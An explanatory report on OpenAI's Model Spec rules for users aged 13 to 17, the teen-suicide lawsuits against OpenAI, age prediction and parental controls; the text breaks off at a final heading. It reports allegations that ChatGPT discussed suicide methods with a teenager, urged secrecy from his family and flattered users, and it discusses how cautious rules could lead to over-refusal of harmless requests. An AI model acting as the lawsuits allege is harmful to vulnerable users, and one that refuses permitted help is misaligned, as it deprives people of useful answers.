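# OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec revision and its rules for teen users

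## The Model Spec, the lawsuits over teen deaths and OpenAI's first promises

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its AI models to behave. On 18 December 2025 it added a section called the Under-18 Principles, for users aged 13 to 17. By then families had sued OpenAI over several suicides, including those of two teenagers. Regulators and senators had begun asking how chatbots affect minors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised teenagers a different ChatGPT from the one adults use.

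### What the Model Spec is

OpenAI published the first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), on 8 May 2024. The company described it as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce training examples, and said it had not yet used the document in that form. Apart from an overview and some commentary for human readers, later versions consist of instructions addressed directly to "the assistant", OpenAI's word for the model as a conversation partner. The instructions cover both ChatGPT and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models.

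The rules in the Model Spec are training targets that a model may not meet. In the version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI wrote, "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", referring to the models the public uses. It repeated the sentence in the April and October versions that year. Readers therefore cannot tell from the document what ChatGPT wrote to a given teenager.

Instructions can conflict, so OpenAI ranks them in a "chain of command". In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, the highest rank is root. Root-level rules come only from the Model Spec, and users, developers and OpenAI's own system messages cannot override them. System-level rules come next, and OpenAI can change those by adding a system message to a conversation. Below them are developers' instructions, then users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user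 who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI gave the user's age as one reason for having a system level. In early 2025, it had used a single top level, "platform", instead of root and system.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The previous autumn, another family had brought a similar suit against Character.AI, which offers role-playing chatbots, and the judge had let most of the claims proceed.

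The Raines allege that their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts within months. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a farewell note. Fortune (2025) reported that, by the suit's counts, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. Some replies contained crisis resources, but many did not.

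The parents attribute their son's death to ChatGPT's design. They say Altman brought forward the 2024 release of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to beat Google, leaving no time for proper safety testing. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they asked for mandatory age verification, parental consent and parental controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm.

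In its court response on 25 November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and said that the full chat history showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts went back years before he first used it. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, whose terms of use forbid asking it for advice about self-harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that OpenAI also cited a clause limiting its liability. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in a Claims Journal article with the same headline (2025).

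One long chat history could contain both more than 100 referrals to help and 1,275 mentions of suicide. The messages between the referrals are what matter, but outsiders could not check them in November 2025 because OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family's complaint had used selected passages that needed more context. On 17 December, the day before it published the teen rules, it added that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

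### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on suicide?

In October 2025 the Raines amended their suit and made the Model Spec central to it. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the family now accused OpenAI of relaxing its self-harm safeguards in the months before Adam's death. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, described this as a change in legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

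Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide and self-harm in two steps. From July 2022, the Raines say, OpenAI's behaviour guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide with a line such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the first Model Spec replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" to a chapter on taking extra care in risky situations.

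The published texts bear out part of this.

| Version | Ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm | Rank of the ban | Leaving a mental-health conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | Present, under "information hazards" | A rule that users and developers cannot override | The assistant "should not" |
| 12 February 2025 | Present, under "risky situations" | Platform, then the highest | The assistant "should never" |
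| 11 April 2025 | Same wording as February | Platform | Same wording as February |
| 27 October 2025 | Present, and wider | Root, the highest | Same wording as February |

OpenAI did move the ban in February 2025, but it kept the ban at the highest rank and kept a model answer in which the assistant declines to describe methods and points to a crisis line. The text therefore contradicts the plaintiffs' side's claim in *News Alert* that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to a mere duty of care. Edelson PC concedes in the complaint that the February version still forbade encouraging or enabling self-harm. The phrase that the plaintiffs' side quotes as the weaker replacement, about trying to prevent "imminent real-world harm", belongs to a neighbouring rule, which OpenAI illustrates with gas leaks, unsteady scaffolding and a first attempt at using a chainsaw.

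Their account also reads the older guidelines more broadly than the wording supports. The 2022 self-harm category covered "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not obviously asking for such content, so the category did not clearly require a flat refusal of "any discussion", though OpenAI may have trained its models to be stricter than its written guidelines.

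The Raines have a stronger case against the instruction to stay in the conversation, which OpenAI hardened from "should not" to "should never" in February 2025. They say this created a contradiction because ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. On paper the two rules are compatible, since an assistant can refuse to discuss methods and keep talking to the person. OpenAI clearly meant it that way, because it marks as a violation a reply in which the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. The ban on reinforcing self-harm also outranks the instruction to stay, which sits at user level. A decent argument for the policy is that a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. In practice, though, every further message is another chance for the safeguards to fail, and the Raines asked the court for the opposite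 rule, an automatic end to the conversation.

The plaintiffs' evidence that the February text changed ChatGPT's behaviour rests on timing. According to *News Alert*, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of them with self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, 17% of them with such language. That increase is frightening, but the figures do not show what caused it. OpenAI tells its models to follow the version of the Model Spec they were trained on, so the publication date is not the date ChatGPT changed. To prove the link, the plaintiffs would need OpenAI's training records. The replies they quote would also have broken the February rules, including one against "normalizing harmful behavior". If the quotations are accurate, the more serious failure was that ChatGPT did not do what the Model Spec required, which is also a reason not to assume that any later rule, however strict,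 protects users by itself.

OpenAI's Model Spec of 11 April 2025 kept the existing wording on self-harm and mental health. OpenAI changed it in the October version, published five days after the date the plaintiffs gave for their amended complaint. That version extended the ban to delusions and mania, and told the assistant to treat hints as a risk to life when the context strongly suggests one, even if the user never mentions suicide. In one new example, a user reports losing a job and then asks where to buy an object that could be used for self-harm. The assistant should offer help and not address the shopping question. OpenAI kept the instruction never to quit the conversation, with no exception for minors.

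### More suits, and pressure from government

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts. The Japanese incident register 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let us remember who did what") summarises an Associated Press story on them. Four of the seven users had died by suicide, three of them adults and one a minor, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey of Georgia. The three who survived were all adults, and several of their cases were about delusions. Rules for under-18s would have covered one of the seven users. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

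On 25 August, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about children's safety. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots and said its safeguards had not worked. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion-like chatbots on minors. The FTC issued the order under its power to study an industry and was not accusing any company of breaking the law. Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September, and in late October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

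The litigation has grown a great deal since. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) that a court had joined a number of the mental-health cases into a single California proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Florida became the first state to sue, in June 2026. Eight others followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents its product was safe when it was not, and add that it collected children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Private plaintiffs also filed new suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

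There is no exact public total of the lawsuits. A Platformer report, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), put the private suits at "dozens" and mentioned another by British Columbia. OpenAI responded that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. The allegations about Adam Raine's death remain unproven. No verdict or settlement has been reported in the Raine case, and 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう still listed it as ongoing after the states had sued.

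### What OpenAI promised before December

OpenAI published its first response, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the Raines filed their lawsuit. In a concession that Edelson PC quote at length, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT refers a suicidal user to a helpline early on, as it should, but gives a reply much later in the exchange that its safeguards were meant to prevent. This is close to what the Raines say happened to their son.

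Alongside OpenAI's concession, the lawyers cited two test results from the technical report released with its next model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% in dialogues of several turns. These are results on test sets, not failure rates among real users, but they are consistent with the concession. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months, far longer than a dialogue of several turns. In the post containing that concession, OpenAI also promised to strengthen safeguards in longer conversations and to calm conversations with people in crisis, Fortune reported.

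Altman went further on 16 September, the day of the Senate hearing. In a statement titled *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he acknowledged that these three aims conflict and said OpenAI would put safety first for teenagers while giving adults wide freedom and strong privacy. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treat them as minors when in doubt. ChatGPT would not flirt with minors or discuss suicide or self-harm with them, even in creative writing. If a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

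Read literally, OpenAI's promise not to discuss suicide with teenagers conflicts with its instruction never to quit a conversation about mental health, which it republished unchanged six weeks later. OpenAI's approach also depends on telling teenagers from adults, which became more important in October, when Altman announced looser limits for adults that would allow erotica.

OpenAI published the last document before the December revision, the Teen Safety Blueprint, on 6 November, the same day the seven new suits were filed. OpenAI wrote it partly for lawmakers, and it mainly proposes a standard for AI companies in general rather than setting deadlines. The company said it was already applying that standard itself.

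The promises, by date:

- 26 August 2025: stronger safeguards in long conversations; better de-escalation when a user is in crisis; easier access to emergency services; parental controls "soon".
- 2 September 2025: parental controls within a month, with alerts to parents when OpenAI's systems detect a teenager in acute distress.
- 16 September 2025: age prediction, with the under-18 version as the default in cases of doubt; no flirtatious talk with minors; no discussion of suicide or self-harm with them, even in fiction; contact with parents, or with the authorities if harm is imminent and the parents are out of reach.
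- 6 November 2025: age estimation that respects privacy; separate content rules for under-18s; the teen rules whenever age is uncertain; parental controls for families; product features that draw on research into young people's well-being.

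## What the Under-18 Principles require

OpenAI wrote the Under-18 Principles as a single rule, "Prioritize safety for teens", about a page long. It contains four commitments, six areas of particular risk and a paragraph on how to decline a request. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of 18 December, the principles had already guided its protections for users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up. The rule therefore put some existing practice into writing, so ChatGPT's answers probably did not change abruptly on that date.

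OpenAI left most of the Model Spec unchanged. In a post quoted by SQ Magazine, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe described the update as the new section plus "a few smaller edits and simplifications". The version of 27 October 2025 is therefore a fair baseline. It had no section for teenagers, so on paper the same rules on self-harm, sexual content and dangerous activities covered teenagers and adults. Those rules still apply to both, and the new section opens by confirming that everything in "Stay in bounds", the Model Spec's chapter of safety limits, continues to hold for teens.

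### The four commitments

OpenAI expects the assistant to do four things when it talks to a teenager:

- Put safety first. If a serious safety concern conflicts with something else the teen wants, the assistant should choose the safer option. OpenAI's example of an interest that gives way is "maximum intellectual freedom".
- Promote real-world support, by steering teens towards family, friends and local professionals.
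- Treat teens like teens, with warmth and respect, neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.
- Be transparent about what it can and cannot do, and remind teens that it is not human.

The commitment to safety changes the most. In the October version, OpenAI listed helpfulness and freedom first among its general principles and promised to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a sheet comparing the adult and teen versions of ChatGPT, makes the same distinction. The model should balance safety, helpfulness and autonomy for adults, and OpenAI adds protection from harmful topics and encouragement to seek support offline for teens.

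The principle "Treat teens like teens" is much vaguer. OpenAI set one standard for everyone from 13 to 17, but an answer that suits a 17-year-old may be wrong for a 13-year-old.

### What is new in each risk area

For each of the six areas, OpenAI named or described the general rule and then explained how it applies to teens. The amount of new material varies a lot from area to area.

| Risk area | Rule for users of every age | Addition for ages 13 to 17 |
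|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | No romanticising of suicide or self-harm, and no instructions | Little: a fictional, hypothetical, historical or educational setting makes no difference |
| Romantic or erotic roleplay | No roleplay that could undermine real-world ties | No immersive romantic roleplay, first-person intimacy or romantic pairing of the assistant with a teen |
| Graphic or explicit detail | Limits on gore and on explicit sexual or violent detail | Limits hold in educational discussions too; no first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if mild |
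| Dangerous activities and substances | No actionable instructions for harmful or unlawful acts | Also covers some activities that are legal for adults but riskier for adolescents, such as stunts and age-restricted challenges |
| Body image and disordered eating | No encouraging or enabling of unhealthy eating | Extra care to avoid appearance critiques, image comparisons, gendered ideals and restrictive eating advice |
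| Keeping secrets about harm | A balance between autonomy and safety | More weight on safety; no teaching minors to hide messages, symptoms or supplies linked to unsafe behaviour from trusted caregivers |

The rules on self-harm, the subject of the lawsuits, changed least. OpenAI told the assistant to "continue to uphold" the existing ban, even when a teenager gives a reason for asking, such as needing the details for a novel.

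The wording is also narrower than Altman's September promise of no discussion at all. Under the December rule, the assistant may not romanticise suicide or give instructions for it, but it can still talk with a teenager about suicidal thoughts. Altman's promise had conflicted with OpenAI's instruction that the assistant never quit such a conversation, and on paper the December rule settles that conflict in favour of talking. But the section doesn't cover long conversations, which OpenAI had conceded in August were a weakness. In its December announcement, OpenAI addressed long sessions with a product feature that reminds users to take breaks.

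The roleplay bans are much stricter than the general rules. An adult may be able to play out a love story with ChatGPT as long as it does not damage the adult's real relationships, but a teenager may not do so at all. OpenAI used its firmest wording for this ban, saying the assistant "cannot engage" in such scenes.

The ban on violent roleplay covers first-person scenes even when they are neither graphic nor explicit. Read literally, it forbids ChatGPT from running a text adventure with a sword fight for a 16-year-old. OpenAI may not have intended this, but a model trained on the current wording could still learn to refuse such requests.

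Dangerous activities raise a similar problem. "Risky behaviors" might include a backflip on a trampoline or a first solo hike, and the assistant has to judge which of them pose a heightened risk to adolescents. OpenAI also calls the list "non-exhaustive", so teenagers may face extra limits on topics that aren't on it.

### What root level means here

OpenAI placed the rule at root level, so a teenager cannot switch it off by claiming a parent's permission or by asking ChatGPT to pretend the user is 25. A company that builds a romantic character on OpenAI's models also cannot override the rule where it applies.

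In a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI used the example of a user who asks for a roast. The assistant should generally go along with it, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. But if a 14-year-old uploads a selfie and asks for a roast, a root-level rule requires extra care with critiques of appearance, and the teen's consent does not override it.

Putting the teen rule at root level is a little odd, because OpenAI has a system level partly so that it can vary rules by age. In October, OpenAI had also described root rules as mostly prohibitions, needed across the broad range of users, but the teen rule covers one age group and includes positive duties, such as speaking warmly. To relax the rule, OpenAI would now have to change the Model Spec rather than use a system message.

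That protection depends on the model recognizing when the rule applies. In a smaller December edit, OpenAI added a note that the system may tell the model to follow the Under-18 Principles "in a particular conversation". Without that signal, the model may treat a 15-year-old as an adult, however high the rule ranks. It is also unclear whether the principles apply outside ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that they apply to "users ages 13–17", and its definition of a user includes people on other companies' apps, but it presented the section as a description of ChatGPT.

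Requirements of the same rank can also differ in strictness. The same root-level rule bans romance absolutely but tells the assistant to "take extra care" on body image, which leaves room for judgement.

### How the assistant should refuse

OpenAI says that when the assistant refuses a teen's request, it should acknowledge the teen's concern, offer a safer alternative such as educational material or a way of coping, and suggest a trusted adult or professional. It can suggest parents, guardians, teachers, counsellors and helplines. If the teen seems to be in immediate danger, the assistant should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. When in doubt, it should err on the side of caution.

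Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each ask ChatGPT for an intermittent fasting plan, which limits eating to certain hours or days. OpenAI names intermittent fasting as an example of advice that may be acceptable for adults, so the assistant can write the adult a plan, perhaps with a suggestion to check with a doctor first. If the adult then describes signs of an eating disorder, the general rule against enabling unhealthy eating applies, and the assistant should stop helping with the plan.

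The assistant should not give the 15-year-old the plan. A reply that follows the prescribed structure might acknowledge that the teen wants to feel healthier, offer ideas for regular meals around school and sport, and suggest talking to a parent, a school nurse or a doctor. If the teen says they have eaten nothing for days and fainted, the reply should first urge them to get emergency help.

If the 15-year-old were writing about fasting diets for a health class, the assistant could presumably explain them, because an explanation is not advice. A harder case is a teen who is fasting for Ramadan and asks what to eat before dawn. The teen will probably fast whatever ChatGPT answers, and good information would make the fast safer, but a model that errs on the side of caution may refuse because the request involves a minor restricting food. OpenAI did not address religious fasting or doctor-prescribed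 diets in the section.

### Information and privacy

The ban on self-harm instructions in educational contexts restricts learning only a little. A student working on suicide prevention needs to know about warning signs, treatment and how to talk to a friend, and the assistant can explain all of these without describing methods.

The limits on explicit detail are more likely to interfere with useful answers. A teenager studying a genocide needs a truthful account of what happened, and one asking about contraception needs frank answers. An answer can be frank without being explicit, but the assistant has to judge where the line is, and OpenAI has told it to be cautious when unsure.

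Substance use raises the same difficulty with more at stake. A 16-year-old whose friend has drunk too much at a party needs to know when to call an ambulance. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", and an assistant that follows the teen rule sensibly would give it and advise finding an adult. But that promise is in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers. The instruction to err on the side of caution is part of a root-level rule for the model, so in a close case the model has a stronger instruction to withhold information than to provide it.

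OpenAI carefully limited its rule on privacy. The assistant should not teach a minor to hide anything related to unsafe behaviour from "trusted" caregivers. The rule does not require it to report a teen to anyone, or to refuse a question about keeping a diary private. It also does not stop the assistant from helping a teenager hide helpline calls from a violent father, provided the assistant understands the situation. This condition is hard to meet because many teenagers will not explain why they want to hide something, and the assistant cannot check whether a parent is trustworthy. OpenAI's list of people to turn to helps here, since it includes teachers, counsellors and helplines as well as parents.

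Parents have gained only limited access to these conversations. Elgan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that they still could not read their teens' chats after OpenAI extended its safety notifications in August 2026. A teenager can therefore confide in ChatGPT with considerable privacy, although the chatbot should not help conceal a danger.

### The American Psychological Association's review

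OpenAI described the principles as grounded in developmental science but cited no studies in the section or the announcement. It pointed instead to outside experts and named only one that had seen the principles, the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists.

The APA's role was limited. According to OpenAI, the APA reviewed "an early draft" and offered insights "for the long term". OpenAI did not publish the APA's comments or explain what it changed in response. The announcement also includes general advice from Arthur C. Evans Jr, the APA's chief executive. He encourages AI developers to take precautions suited to young people's development and to be more protective of younger users, and he wants children to balance AI with human contact. He does not mention the Under-18 Principles or endorse the final text.

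*Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) described the guidelines as the product of a collaboration with the APA, but OpenAI's own account supports only the claim that the APA reviewed them.

Evans recommends that adults "thoroughly" supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them. OpenAI encourages these discussions and published a family guide to support them, but thorough supervision is difficult when parents cannot read the chats.

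### Feelings and consciousness: August 2026

OpenAI tightened the teen rules on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the updated version "goes beyond blocking romantic or sexualized roleplay". ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teens, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

The December bans on romance mainly covered roleplay and intimate scenes. The August wording extends to ordinary conversation, where a chatbot might imply a feeling by greeting a teenager with "I missed you" before helping with algebra. It also rules out claiming to care, which the December rules allowed as long as the assistant reminded teens it is not human.

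It also makes the commitment to warmth harder to carry out. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is a natural way to answer someone in distress, but taken literally it expresses a feeling. A model that avoids every such phrase may sound cold when a teenager has admitted something painful, while using them freely may make it seem like a friend with an inner life.

Emotional dependence is even harder to control by rule because it builds up over weeks. A teenager could come to rely on ChatGPT because it is patient and available every night, even if no single reply encourages them to.

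### Weapons: October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

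The next day, OpenAI announced a larger change for teens in a separate post about violence. It planned to filter out more operational detail about weapons and security systems for users it classifies as teens, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). ChatGPT already had to refuse help with violence and limit help that could let teens find or obtain weapons. Teens can still ask how to prevent or defuse violence, and get support or help reaching a trusted adult.

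*OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reported that the new limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". For adults, ChatGPT is to become more guarded about information that could be misused when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI wrote in a post that it was "working to apply those stricter limits" to anyone it predicts is under 18, with or without such signs (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

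This goes further than the December approach to dangerous activities. OpenAI had already restricted some things for teens that adults may legally do, and now it is restricting information because of who is asking. The case for this is that a chatbot often cannot detect intent, and a teenager planning an attack has every reason to sound harmless. But the restriction also affects the far larger number of teenagers with ordinary reasons to ask, such as a 17-year-old who hunts with family or competes in target shooting. How much information they lose depends on what OpenAI counts as operational detail. Instructions for storing a rifle safely, for instance, are practical information about a weapon, but they also prevent deaths.

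Other parts of the October plan also apply to adults. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes the cut in practical weapons information for under-18s from limits for all ages, such as less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when a user of any age seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). This contrasts with OpenAI's 2025 instruction never to leave a conversation about mental health, since a teenager fixated on violence may also be suicidal. OpenAI expected to start introducing the new safeguards within weeks of the announcement.

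## How ChatGPT decides who gets the teen rules

These rules apply to a teenager only once OpenAI has marked their account as under 18. Suppose a 15-year-old girl opens a ChatGPT account. If she gives her real age, OpenAI places her directly in ChatGPT for Teens, as it does everyone who states an age between 13 and 17. If she enters a birth year that makes her 19, OpenAI has to detect that she is younger using age prediction, a machine-learning estimate of whether an account belongs to someone under 18.

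Once the account is marked as a teen's, OpenAI's system can instruct the model to follow the Under-18 Principles in that user's conversations. Outside the model, automated classifiers check for signs of danger, a linked parent can switch off features, and human reviewers decide whether some concerns are serious enough to alert that parent.

If a teen gives a false birth year and age prediction fails to catch it, even a root-level rule for teens will not apply. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the teen version goes to "every under-18 it can detect".

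### From promise to rollout

OpenAI committed to age prediction on 16 September 2025, the day of Altman's statement on teen safety. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company promised to use the under-18 version in cases of doubt and to give adults a way to prove their age. It warned that even the best systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It called parental controls the most reliable tool for families in the meantime, but these did not cover teenagers who had given a false age and had no linked parent.

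That gap still existed when OpenAI published the Under-18 Principles in December. OpenAI said it was "in the early stages" of rolling out age prediction and repeated its promise to default to the teen version. It expanded the rollout on 20 January 2026, for consumer plans only, with the EU to follow within weeks.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has stated. By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics a user talks about. Topics probably help a good deal, but they can mislead. Someone who asks about quadratic equations every weekday afternoon may be a pupil, a maths teacher or a parent helping with homework.

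A new account has almost no history, so OpenAI's promise, read strictly, would put every new adult in the teen version. In practice the company seems to accept a stated adult age at first. According to its help page, an account may later move from the adult version to ChatGPT for Teens if an updated prediction suggests that the user is under 18. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found in October 2026 that ChatGPT never moved the non-profit's adult-registered test accounts to the teen version.

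### How often the estimate is wrong

OpenAI gave no error rate when it launched age prediction. The best available figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which found that the system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeated the figure and put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would have classified about 12 million minors as adults.

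OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The 12% figure covers an unspecified period and may be out of date. The figure attracted attention because OpenAI was preparing an "adult mode" with erotic text chats. The company's advisory council had unanimously opposed the feature, partly because it expected minors to find ways to use it. OpenAI postponed the feature that month.

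No comparable figure exists for how often the system mistakes adults for teenagers, but reports show that it happens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been put in teen mode, and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics might be responsible.

The two errors are easier to compare on a sample of one million accounts. A Reuters story carried by LexisNexis put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in January 2026. If 100 million of them, or one in eight, were minors, the sample would contain 125,000 minors and 875,000 adults. If the system mistook 12% of minors for adults, as reported, it would treat 15,000 minors as adults and place the other 110,000 in the teen version.

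The error rate for adults has to be assumed. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would restrict 43,750 adults, almost three for every minor it missed. Adults would then make up 28% of users in the teen version. This happens even though the adult error rate in this example is less than half the rate for minors, because there are seven times as many adults.

### Where to set the threshold

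A classifier of this kind typically produces a score, and its operator chooses the score above which an account is treated as under 18. Lowering that threshold identifies more minors but also restricts more adults. The table uses the same million accounts. The 12% in the middle row comes from reporting, and the other error rates are assumptions to illustrate this tradeoff.

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of the teen version |
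|---|---|---|---|
| High: misses 30% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 37,500 | 8,750 | 9% |
| Middle: misses 12%, flags 5% | 15,000 | 43,750 | 28% |
| Low: misses 4%, flags 15% | 5,000 | 131,250 | 52% |

On these numbers, moving from the high threshold to the middle one restricts fewer than two extra adults for each extra minor protected, while moving from the middle to the low one restricts almost nine. Finding the last few minors means restricting many more adults because, on the available signals, those minors look like adults.

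OpenAI's promise to choose the teen version when in doubt implies a low threshold for treating a user as a minor. If the model estimates a 30% chance that an account belongs to a minor, a system that picks the likelier answer would treat the user as an adult, while a cautious one would treat them as a teen. OpenAI has not published its threshold. A 12% miss rate suggests either that the threshold was not very low at the time or that many teenagers are hard to distinguish from adults.

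There is a good case for applying the teen rules when ChatGPT is unsure of a user's age. An adult who is wrongly restricted will notice and can prove their age, but a 15-year-old with adult access has little reason to report it, so that mistake may last until the prediction changes. It can also do more harm, because the teenager may lose protection during a crisis, while the adult loses some content for a while. However, a cautious threshold pushes more adults towards an identity check, which many dislike.

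### Proving an adult age

Adults prove their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If it confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account. Adults who prefer not to verify their age can usually keep using ChatGPT with the teen limits, though verification may be required in some cases, according to OpenAI's help page. Verification is not available to every account.

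One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar wrote, "Great way to force people to upload selfies." Others feared that OpenAI was preparing to demand identification from everyone. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objected that the system has to analyse how each person uses ChatGPT to estimate their age, and gathers ever more data as it does so, even from people who never upload anything.

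OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days of verification. TechRadar understood that Persona passed back only a yes or a no, but according to the later help page, OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction.

This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about OpenAI keeping their photographs, but a weaker one to people who don't want to give any company a face scan. It also largely fails to answer Biometric Update's objection, because the main way to stop OpenAI from estimating your age is to verify it with Persona. Users can otherwise write to the company to object.

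### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, almost four months before the broad rollout of age prediction. Either the parent or the teen can send an invitation, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several teens, but a teen can link to only one parent at a time, so when parents live apart, only one can receive alerts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists no step that requires proof that the adult is the teen's parent.

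A linked parent can block ChatGPT during set "quiet hours" and turn off voice, image generation, memory and several other features. The teen can see these settings but cannot change them. Most features are on by default, including the use of the teen's conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and quiet hours are off, so a parent who never opens the settings changes little.

Parents may also be able to turn off the "Reduce sensitive content" filter, which covers things like graphic material, viral challenges and romantic roleplay. OpenAI says this removes only that filter and does not turn a teen's account into an adult one. The Under-18 Principles should therefore still apply, since they rank at root level.

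The weakest point is that either the parent or the teen can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent if the teen does so, but the parent still loses control over the settings and stops getting alerts.

A mistaken age estimate can have the same effect. When ChatGPT identifies a linked teen as 18 or older, it ends the link, removes the teen protections and notifies both the parent and the teen. A parent who knows the child is 16 cannot correct the mistake directly because, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teen can complete the age check. The parent has to persuade the teen to complete it and give up adult access.

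### What triggers a parental alert

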